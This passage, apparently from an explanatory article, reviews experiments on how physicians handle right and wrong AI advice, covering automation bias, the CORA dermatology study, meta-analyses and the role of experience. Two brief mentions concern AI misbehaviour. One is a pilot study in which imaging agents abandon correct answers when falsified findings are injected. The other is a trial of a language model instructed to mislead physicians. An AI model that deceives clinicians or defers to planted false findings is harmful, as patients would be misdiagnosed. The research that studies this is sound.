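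It also treats planted errors as typical of the errors a model makes on its own. Real errors probably fall more often on difficult cases, which physicians might have got wrong anyway, so a wrong suggestion lowers their accuracy less. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), for example, found that on cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right about 25% of the time with or without its help. The paper concludes that clinicians do not rely heavily on an AI when it is wrong. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it, because clinicians who were right only 25% of the time without help had little accuracy to lose.

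The 28-point drop is the effect of being offered wrong advice, whether or not participants consulted the model. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted it. If the other 30% were unaffected, the drop among those who did was closer to 40 points per wrong answer. A product that shows its suggestion unasked might therefore do more harm per error than the model did in the trial.

The figure of 2.8 points describes the shortfall from a model that never errs, which no hospital can buy. To compare the model with no model at all, let *g* be the number of points that right advice adds to a physician's unaided score. Having the model then changes the average score by

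*g* − 28*e*

When 10% of the advice is wrong, physicians benefit on average if correct advice raises their scores by more than 2.8 points. We can't estimate this gain, *g*, from the Lahore trial because it didn't measure how physicians scored without advice.

### A fall below unaided accuracy

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did measure it, in a 2023 JAMA study. Their AI was an image model that read chest X-rays. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read online descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. Each patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, some combination of these, or none. The AI scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100.

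Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased versions of the model. One version tended to predict pneumonia in anyone over 80, and another tended to predict heart failure in patients with obesity. Of the 457 clinicians, 418 completed all nine cases.

| Condition | Diagnosis correct | Change from unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
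| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |

Treatment suffered as well. Clinicians chose the right treatment for 70.3% of patients on their own and for 55.1% after biased predictions.

People often attribute this result, a fall below what clinicians achieve alone, to the Lahore trial. The size of the apparent harm depends on the comparison. If Jabbour and colleagues had compared the biased AI only with the standard one, as the Lahore trial did, they would have reported a gap of 14.2 points. About a fifth of that gap would have been the missing benefit of the standard AI rather than harm from the biased one. The Lahore gap must also include some of each, in unknown proportion.

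Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. Part of the reason is that someone who is right 73% of the time can gain at most 27 percentage points from good advice but can lose up to 73 from bad advice. If a hospital's predictions were a random mix of biased and standard ones, its clinicians would do worse than with no AI once more than about one in five predictions was biased. That threshold depends on the biases Jabbour and colleagues built in, which affected particular kinds of patients, and on a standard model that helped only slightly.

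Other experiments had similar results. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found thirteen studies that reported results separately for right and wrong AI advice. Participants agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, so they evidently filtered it to some extent, but it still often lowered their diagnostic performance. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians considerably, but that biased responses took away much of this gain.

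Jabbour and colleagues' experiment shows harm, but not that clinicians deferred because the adviser was a machine. The design came close to testing this, since each clinician had help from a hypothetical colleague for the ninth patient, but that colleague always recommended the correct diagnosis and treatment. A colleague who sometimes made the same mistakes as the biased AI would have provided the missing comparison.

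### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In a vignette, the evidence against wrong advice is in the case notes, and a physician may lack the knowledge to interpret it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the disease and the drug, so the only evidence came from watching whether patients recovered.

Doctors recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform, took part in two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants after exclusions. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly labeled 30 of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both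 groups. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
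| Rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The labels changed both what the doctors did and what they believed afterward. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but doctors thought it was fairly effective, especially where the AI had predicted it would work.

The first experiment reflects less badly on the doctors than it seems to, because their own choices helped make the labels appear true. They gave a working drug to far more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. Based on the averages in the table, a typical doctor would have seen about 19 of 30 patients recover in that group and about 14 of 30 in the other. To notice that the drug worked equally well in both groups, a doctor would have had to compare only the treated patients. The same thing could happen in a real hospital if a risk score determines who gets treated and the results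 then seem to confirm the score.

That explanation doesn't fit the second experiment. The recovery rate was 70% whatever the doctors did, so they would have seen about 21 of 30 patients recover in each group. Yet their two ratings differed by about 20 points, slightly more than before.

This is good evidence that doctors can stick with an AI's claim despite contrary results, but weaker evidence that they are biased toward machines. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users, who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. In the first of the new experiments, doctors who thought more highly of AI in general, or of this AI in particular, did not follow the labels more closely, although they would be expected to if the effect came from a special trust in machines.

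The ratings may instead reflect a common error in judging cause and effect. People notice that patients took a drug and got better, but overlook how many would have got better without it. Consistent with this, doctors in the second experiment who gave the drug to more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them, with a correlation of 0.57. If so, the AI's label mattered mainly because it determined whom the doctors treated.

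Vinas and colleagues also defend the doctors' deference to the AI as adaptive. Medicine trains people to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to, and participants knew nothing about the disease or about whether anyone had validated the AI. Deferring was reasonable at first but less so after 60 patients. Deference also does not explain why doctors in the second experiment rated a useless drug above zero even for patients the AI had classified as insensitive to it.

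### The same advice under a human or a machine label

The most direct test of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection is to give physicians identical wrong advice and change only its supposed author. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say* with 265 physicians in the United States and Canada, 138 of them radiologists and 127 from internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight cases, each with a chest X-ray, a short history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two.

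Half the physicians read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained model, and the rest read that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on par with experts in the field, so participants had no reason to think one source more reliable than the other.

Wrong advice made physicians much less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better. Among radiologists, 28% accepted the wrong diagnosis both times they were given one, as did 42% of the others. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

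Asking physicians whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to predict what they will do with its advice. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, an experiment on summaries and treatment recommendations, found a similar dislike among psychiatrists, who rated identical information lower when it was labeled as AI. This preference disappeared for recommendations that were wrong. The experiment collected ratings rather than treatment decisions, so it does not show whether the dislike would have protected any patients.

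Gaube and colleagues' null result supports the view that wrong information misleads physicians regardless of its source, but it does not prove that the source is irrelevant. Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, and the margins of error are wide enough that the odds of a correct answer could be about twice as high under one label as under the other. The experiment also had no group without advice, so, like the Lahore trial, it compared right advice with wrong advice. Its scoring counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's own alternative was wrong.

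Two other experiments with physicians hint that advice influences them somewhat more when it comes from a machine. In one of them, a later study by the same group, all the advice was correct (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The 222 physicians were somewhat more accurate overall when they believed the advice came from an AI, but the differences were 3 to 4% and not significant in either specialty group alone. If physicians accept right advice more readily from a machine, they might accept wrong advice more readily too, but this study did not test that.

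*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion shifted their prescriptions significantly, but information about other doctors' prescriptions did not. However, the AI recommended a dose, while the doctors had to decide for themselves what to make of their colleagues' prescriptions. They might well have followed a single recommendation from a respected colleague just as closely.

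Experiments with lay people generally agree with the 2021 result. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, had people judge X-rays for broken bones with advice from an "AI" or from "other participants". In their first experiment, 46 people accepted 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice. They took about 90 milliseconds longer over advice from the AI, which the researchers interpret as extra caution, but the label did not affect how often they agreed. The delay persisted in a second experiment that attributed the human advice to expert radiologists.

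One experiment outside medicine included every group that the clinical studies lack. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 university students assessed résumés with no advice, advice labeled as human, or advice labeled as AI. Students without advice were right 68.2% of the time. Correct advice raised this to 72.7% and incorrect advice lowered it to 57.6%, so the harm from wrong advice was again more than twice the benefit from right advice. Overall performance did not differ significantly among the three groups, and this time advice labeled as human did not reliably produce better results than advice labeled as AI.

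On this evidence, a large bias specific to machines looks unlikely, at least for short written advice from a source that physicians believe to be as good as an expert, but a modest one remains possible. Language models could be a special case, since none of these label experiments used one. Sánchez reviewed the wider literature and notes that the studies identified did not directly test whether the fluent language of generative models makes automation bias more likely.

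### A trial that would separate the explanations

A trial could distinguish the two explanations by giving physicians the same vignettes under three conditions: no advice, advice labeled as a language model's, and the same advice, word for word, labeled as a specialist colleague's. Comparison with the no-advice group would show whether wrong advice lowers physicians' accuracy. Comparison between the two labels would show whether wrong advice misleads physicians more when they think it came from a language model.

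Both advisers would need the same stated track record, and it would have to be true. Researchers could tell physicians that the source was right in 85% of similar cases, then show them 20 vignettes, three of them with wrong advice. That error rate would be closer to realistic use than the one in Lahore, and researchers could calculate how much deference the record justified, as in the example of myasthenia and ALS. Some of the errors should be ones a model made, because planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

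Each physician should see only one label. Gaube and colleagues chose this arrangement because people who see both may guess the purpose of the experiment and adjust their answers. The advice must also arrive in the same format under both labels. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), a pilot study of AI agents rather than physicians, illustrates the problem with using different formats. Its strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a false finding was attributed to a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. But the tool's finding was structured data that the model had to request, while the radiologist's was ordinary prose that it received without a request. Roy and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the source or the delivery made the difference, and they propose testing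 every combination of the two.

An equivalent study of physicians would vary the stated source of the advice and its style separately. Some physicians would receive a bare diagnosis and others a fluent paragraph of reasons. In each group, half would be told that the advice came from a model and half that it came from a colleague. This design would also test the "fluency trap", but it would omit the back-and-forth of a real chat, where a physician can question the model about an electromyogram that isn't in the file.

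The trial would have to be much larger than Lahore's. If physicians reject about 60% of wrong advice, the trial would need roughly 380 answers to wrong advice under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between labels. With three such answers per physician, that is about 130 physicians per label. Detecting a 5-point difference would take over 500 physicians per label. The trial would need even more physicians because answers from the same physician tend to be similar, and more again if each group were split by the style of the advice. Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment had about 265 such answers per label, too few to detect a small difference reliably.

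If accuracy fell equally under both labels, and by more than the advisers' record could justify, the problem would be that physicians check advice too little, whatever its source. Hospitals would then have as much reason to worry about a confident consultant's note as about a chatbot's. A larger fall under the model's label would be automation bias in the strict sense, and could justify safeguards that apply only to machines. If physicians instead deferred about as much as the record warranted, their mistakes would result from sensible use of a fallible adviser, and the best way to reduce them would be to improve the adviser.

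## Does a physician's check raise or lower accuracy?

Physicians who consult a model may be more accurate than they would be alone but less accurate than the model alone. Emanuel and coauthors are concerned with the shortfall against the model, while Rodman and Zwaan would be satisfied with an improvement over the unaided physician. The same short calculation gives both comparisons, and a study from August 2026 reports nearly every number needed for it.

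### Counting the answers that advice changes

As in the made-up example of 100 patients, assume that advice changes nothing where the physician and the model are both right or both wrong. Its effect on the physician's accuracy is then the errors it corrects minus the right answers it costs. With P standing for a share of all cases:

change in accuracy = P(physician wrong, model right) × adoption rate − P(physician right, model wrong) × (1 − resistance rate)

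The formula does not include the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time adds nothing if the physician is already right about those same patients, while a mediocre model can help a lot if it does well on the cases the physician handles badly.

### 736 decisions in dermatology

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians with CORA, a system that finds passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers from them and cites them. It uses Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers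 did not plant any errors in CORA's answers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. The paper gives the counts for cases where only one of the two was right, and subtraction supplies the rest:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
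| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and the resistance rate was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. Cases where only CORA was right made up 23.2% of the total, and cases where only the physician was right made up 6.5%. The formula gives

23.2 × 0.643 − 6.5 × 0.354 = 12.6 points

The actual gain was 11.8 points. Physicians gave up 23 right answers, but the formula counts only 17 of them. The other six are in the top row of the table, where CORA had also given the right answer. Chanda and colleagues do not explain these six, and it is odd for a physician to abandon a right answer that the model has just confirmed. Some may have clicked the wrong option. Others may have thought the cited passages did not support the answer and concluded that it was wrong. Six out of 473 is a small number, but it accounts for the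 missing 0.8 points.

The same table shows how much right advice helps compared with no advice, which the Lahore trial could not measure. CORA's advice raised physicians' accuracy from 73% to 90% on questions where it was right and lowered it from 52% to 34% where it was wrong, changes of about 16 and 18 points. At those rates, the physicians would have done better without CORA only if it had been wrong on more than about 47% of questions.

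Physicians working alone were much less accurate on the questions that CORA got wrong (52%) than on the others (73%), so to some extent the same questions were hard for both. This overlap limits the harm a wrong answer from the model can do, because the physician would often have been wrong anyway, but it also limits how many of the model's mistakes a physician can catch.

The gain of 11.8 points is probably larger than it would be in practice. The physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, which lowered their unaided scores. No comparison group took a second look at the questions without CORA, and some people correct themselves on a second look. The study also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, less than half of the original set, and a clinic cannot select its patients that way.

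### Where the balance tips

The change in accuracy is zero when the gains and losses in the formula are equal. At the rates in this study, that happens when the cases where only the physician is right outnumber the cases where only the model is right by

0.643 ÷ 0.354 ≈ 1.8 to 1

Beyond that ratio, advice does net harm. The dermatology study was nowhere near it, with 48 cases against 171, or about 0.28 to 1.

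A model can therefore be less accurate than the physician and still be useful. Suppose only the model is right in 10% of cases and only the physician is right in 15%. The model is then five points less accurate, but its advice adds 6.4 points to the physician's accuracy and takes away 5.3, for a net gain of 1.1 points.

The comparison with the model alone works the same way. A physician's check breaks even with the model when the ratio is (1 − 0.643) ÷ 0.646, or about 0.55 to 1. Putting the two thresholds together gives three ranges:

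| Cases where only the physician is right, per case where only the model is right | Most accurate arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | Model alone |
| 0.55 to 1.8 | Physician with the model |
| Above 1.8 | Physician alone |

The middle range exists whenever the adoption and resistance rates add up to more than 100%, that is, when physicians switch to right answers more readily than to wrong ones. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a model together do better than either alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats it as the more compelling reason to involve a person. If the model is just better than the person, anyone can improve by always following it, and the person's role needs a legal or ethical justification.

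The model is more accurate than the physician whenever the ratio is below 1, but between 0.55 and 1 the pair is more accurate than either alone. The accounting therefore does not support the argument by Emanuel and coauthors that an AI that is consistently better than humans alone is also better than humans and AI together. Their conclusion does hold for the dermatology study, where CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), 36 more than the physicians got right with its help.

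A stronger model would probably widen that gap. With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly. If physicians again knew the answer to about half of the questions it missed, and adopted and resisted at the same rates, they would score about 86% by the formula. That is higher than with the weaker model, but about 7 points below the stronger model alone, compared with a gap of about 5 points for the weaker one.

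Those rates would change with a better model. Physicians who learn that a model is nearly always right will presumably adopt more of its answers, and the errors that remain may be harder to recognize. The thresholds of 0.55 and 1.8 apply only to these physicians and this system, and would have to be estimated again for any other pairing.

The formula also counts every wrong answer as equally bad. Physicians in the study corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so the errors they introduced would have to be almost five times as serious, on average, as the errors they fixed to cancel the benefit. That is unlikely across a broad set of questions. It is more plausible for a task such as deciding which moles to biopsy, where a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

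### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues then split the two rates by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own correct answer. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they gave up their correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

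This is the study's most worrying result, and it comes from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance are 17 to 53% with apparent support and 79 to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the true drop could be much smaller or larger than 57 points. Several physicians answered many of the same questions, so the 48 decisions probably reflect fewer than 48 separate mistakes by CORA.

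It is also unclear whether the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians rated the passages after reading CORA's answer. A physician whom the answer had already convinced would tend to find support for it in the passage, so the table would look the same even if the passages had persuaded nobody. The researchers told physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer and repeated this above every rating, but that is hard to do.

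If citations do mislead, one likely reason is that they are relevant but don't prove the point. For the patient in Lahore, a model could cite an accurate passage saying that ALS can cause trouble swallowing. The passage would not help show that she had ALS rather than myasthenia gravis, which also causes it.

These physicians had good reason to follow CORA when a citation seemed to support it. In the cases where only one of the two was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. When no citation seemed to support it, CORA was still right more often, by 50 cases to 25, but the physicians followed it too rarely. They rejected 33 of its 50 right answers and ended with a net gain of 15. Following CORA every time would have given them a net gain of 25.

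Every physician in the study had to rate every source before deciding, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. Ordinary practice requires neither. A busy physician may see a row of footnote numbers and open none of the sources. That could make matters worse, because the presence of citations might then make wrong answers seem as well supported as right ones. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised lay readers' trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. But a physician who ignores citations can't be misled by them. The study has no group without citations, so it can't show which possibility is more likely.

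American regulation exempts some decision support software partly because physicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The physicians in this study were required to review that basis, which helped them reject wrong answers when the evidence looked poor but helped much less when the evidence looked good.

### Good advice that physicians turn down

In the dermatology study, physicians lost 17 right answers by accepting CORA's mistakes and missed another 61 by rejecting its correct advice. Over-reliance therefore lowered their accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and under-reliance lowered it by 8.3. Even if they had rejected all of CORA's wrong answers, they would have gotten 625 right, still fewer than CORA's 644.

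A warning that makes physicians more suspicious of all the model's answers will raise their resistance to its wrong answers but also lower their adoption of its right ones. Only the model was right in 171 cases and only the physician in 48, so losing one percentage point of adoption cancels the accuracy gained from about three and a half points of resistance.

A late 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues made this shortfall well known. Fifty physicians, about half of them still in training, had an hour for up to six diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

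The trial does not show whether physicians got poor answers from GPT-4 or rejected good ones, though people often read it as proof that they ignored good advice. All 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had consulted the model. But the physicians wrote their own instructions, while the researchers had refined the ones behind the 92% score, so many of the physicians may never have seen answers that good.

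The scoring may have widened the gap as well. Answers earned points for diagnoses, findings for and against each one, and next steps. A model can write all of this in seconds, whereas the physicians had about ten minutes per case and may have left out things they knew. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from just three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's 16-point lead over physicians with conventional resources is 2 to 30 points.

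GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial provides little evidence about how good current models are. A later trial by the same group, on treatment and other management decisions, was more favorable to assistance. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not outperform GPT-4 alone, according to the summary in *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026).

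### What the pooled studies add

Emanuel and coauthors rely on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone. People working with AI can miss this demanding standard and still do much better than people alone, as in the dermatology study.

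The meta-analysis is also a poor guide to how physicians perform with current language models. It covered studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. Most of its experiments were outside medicine, though Medical Economics reports that at least 20 were medical.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 publications behind those experiments and found that most had never told participants whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, people can hardly learn when to trust a system. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in studies that gave feedback, but the difference was tentative and nobody had randomly assigned the feedback. Physicians in the dermatology study got no feedback either. In a clinic, feedback often arrives late or not at all, so experiments without it may be more realistic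 than this criticism implies.

Studies confined to medicine have found similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 studies of medical AI in general and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve full complementarity.

Physicians assisted by language models diagnose slightly more accurately, on average, than unaided physicians. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), which would move a physician from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The benefit varied considerably between studies, and the meta-analysis could not establish what made assistance succeed.

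*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter inclusion criteria and covered ten peer-reviewed studies. Assistance from a model raised combined scores for diagnosis and management by 4.88 points. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, runs from −31.65 to 41.42 points. Only two studies contributed to this estimate, which made a very wide interval inevitable, so the lower end doesn't show that a model is likely to lower physicians' scores by 30 points. In studies that also tested the model alone, physicians working with the model did not consistently outperform it.

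Bokov and colleagues add that the 2026 meta-analyses found substantial risks of bias, including publication bias, in the underlying studies. If trials with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, even the small average benefit is overestimated. Wang and Tretow both searched for studies only up to June 2025, so their results don't show how physicians do with the models of late 2026.

### How often the advice could cause harm

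The accounting so far assumes each case has one right answer. But much of a physician's work is deciding on a list of things to do, and a list can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test for this by adapting 100 cases, across ten specialties, from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. The current version of the paper includes models tested in May and June 2026.

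One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the dose as a slower infusion, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

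Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

These are rates of potential harm if someone carried out the advice exactly as written and did nothing else, so they do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would be injured. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. But an error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given it the most extreme rating. The models also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

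A large share of the errors are omissions, which limits what a physician's check can catch, because an incomplete plan may contain nothing false to object to. The resistance rate doesn't measure this problem.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they chose. The score reflected how much of a plan the experts approved of and how much of the appropriate care it covered, with a severe error weighted 24 times as heavily as a mild one. Physicians scored modestly higher when they could use AI, but still below leading language models working alone.

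The chat transcripts suggest why. In the 222 cases where physicians messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant, they sent 1.8 messages on average, and their plans often left out appropriate steps that the model had recommended. Plans were no better in cases where physicians sent more messages.

Physicians also thought of appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. The researchers calculated that if each physician had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plan, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4, so the two were making different mistakes. This is the best evidence so far that a physician and a current model could complement each other on open-ended work.

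This result is a calculation, however, and nobody has shown physicians achieving it. It compares the combined plans with GPT-5.4 as physicians actually used it, with one or two messages, and the model may perform much better with better instructions. Some of the apparent refusals may also reflect writing style, since many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a physician might do without including them in a plan.

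### Finding out who does best at a task

For a given task, a trial would need to fill in the four rows of the dermatology table. Physicians would answer a series of ordinary cases with their usual references, then see the model's answer and make a final decision. The model would answer the same cases from the same information. Experts who don't know the source of each answer would grade the physician, the model and the pair. A comparison group of physicians should reconsider their answers without the model, so that improvement from a second look isn't counted as a benefit of the advice.

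A trial of treatment plans would have to count individual actions instead of whole cases, including appropriate actions that only one of the two proposed. It should weight the actions by severity and set the weights in advance, because the choice of weights could determine which of the two scores higher. The physicians should also be free to ignore the citations. Randomly assigning some of them to rate every source, as in the dermatology study, would show how much that requirement changes the result.

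It is hard to collect enough of a model's mistakes to test whether physicians catch them, and a better model requires a larger trial. Estimating a resistance rate of about 65% to within 10 points takes roughly 87 cases where the physician was right and the model wrong. Such cases made up 6.5% of decisions in the dermatology study, so a trial would need about 1,340 decisions, nearly twice as many as that study had. If a better model reduced such cases to 2% of decisions, the trial would need about 4,400, and even more because decisions by the same physician tend to resemble each other.

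## Can experience, training or explanations help physicians notice errors?

Physicians in the dermatology study gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when CORA contradicted it. A hospital might try to reduce this by relying on senior doctors, teaching physicians how models fail, showing them the model's explanations, or allowing more time per case. Some evidence supports each approach, but most of it concerns average accuracy, and an intervention can raise average accuracy while making physicians worse at catching errors.

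The dermatology counts show how accuracy can rise while physicians become less likely to resist wrong advice. CORA alone was right in 171 decisions, and the physician alone was right in 48. If a new feature made physicians 10 percentage points more likely to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong, they would fix about 17 more of their own mistakes and lose about 5 more right answers. Their accuracy would rise by 1.7 points, but their resistance rate would fall from 64.6% to 54.6%. The feature would look like a success if only accuracy were reported, and Chanda and colleagues warn against average scores for this reason.

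### Experience

The best-known experiment on seniority used a simulated image-reading AI rather than a language model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The simulated AI suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

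| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Radiologists at all three experience levels were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. A department whose software is rarely wrong might therefore see no difference between its junior and senior radiologists until the software makes a mistake.

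Senior radiologists could do better after wrong advice because they know the right answer more often, or because they are more likely to stick to it. Accuracy after wrong advice is roughly unaided accuracy multiplied by the resistance rate, which is the share of correct answers that radiologists keep despite wrong advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 80% of the time alone, their resistance rate was about 57%. The inexperienced radiologists' rate would also be 57% if they would have been right only 35% of the time alone, but 28% if they would have been right 70% of the time. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram. Sánchez treats results from simulated reading experiments as hypotheses still to be tested.

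In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, with and without an image-reading AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. All three groups did about equally well without the AI, so a difference in unaided skill does not explain why the very experienced readers were harder to mislead. However, there were probably only three of them, and a false alarm may be easier to dismiss than a missed aneurysm is to notice.

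Trainees show a similar pattern with written estimates from a language model. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. The residents read descriptions of the images and the AI's estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong half the time.

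Residents early in their training chose the right management for 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For malignant lesions, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%, among residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

Fourth-year residents are unlikely to be better protected than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, who lost 37 points. The errors the residents saw were probably easier to spot. The wrong risk estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the reports already described the relevant findings, whereas someone reading a mammogram has to see the abnormality before it can count as evidence against the AI. The results are also imprecise because each group had only ten residents.

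Residents also rated their confidence in the AI's estimates on a five-point scale. Early-stage residents' median confidence was 4 when the estimate was sound and 3 when it was wrong, so they had some sense of a problem. Advanced residents' median confidence fell from 5 to 1. But noticing a problem did not always lead to the right decision. In 19.4% of the cases where residents classified the lesion correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the management that the estimate implied. For example, a resident might correctly call a lesion suspicious but not order a biopsy because the AI estimated a low risk.

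In a randomized study of 225 physicians, experience did not clearly protect them against a language model instructed to mislead them (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*).

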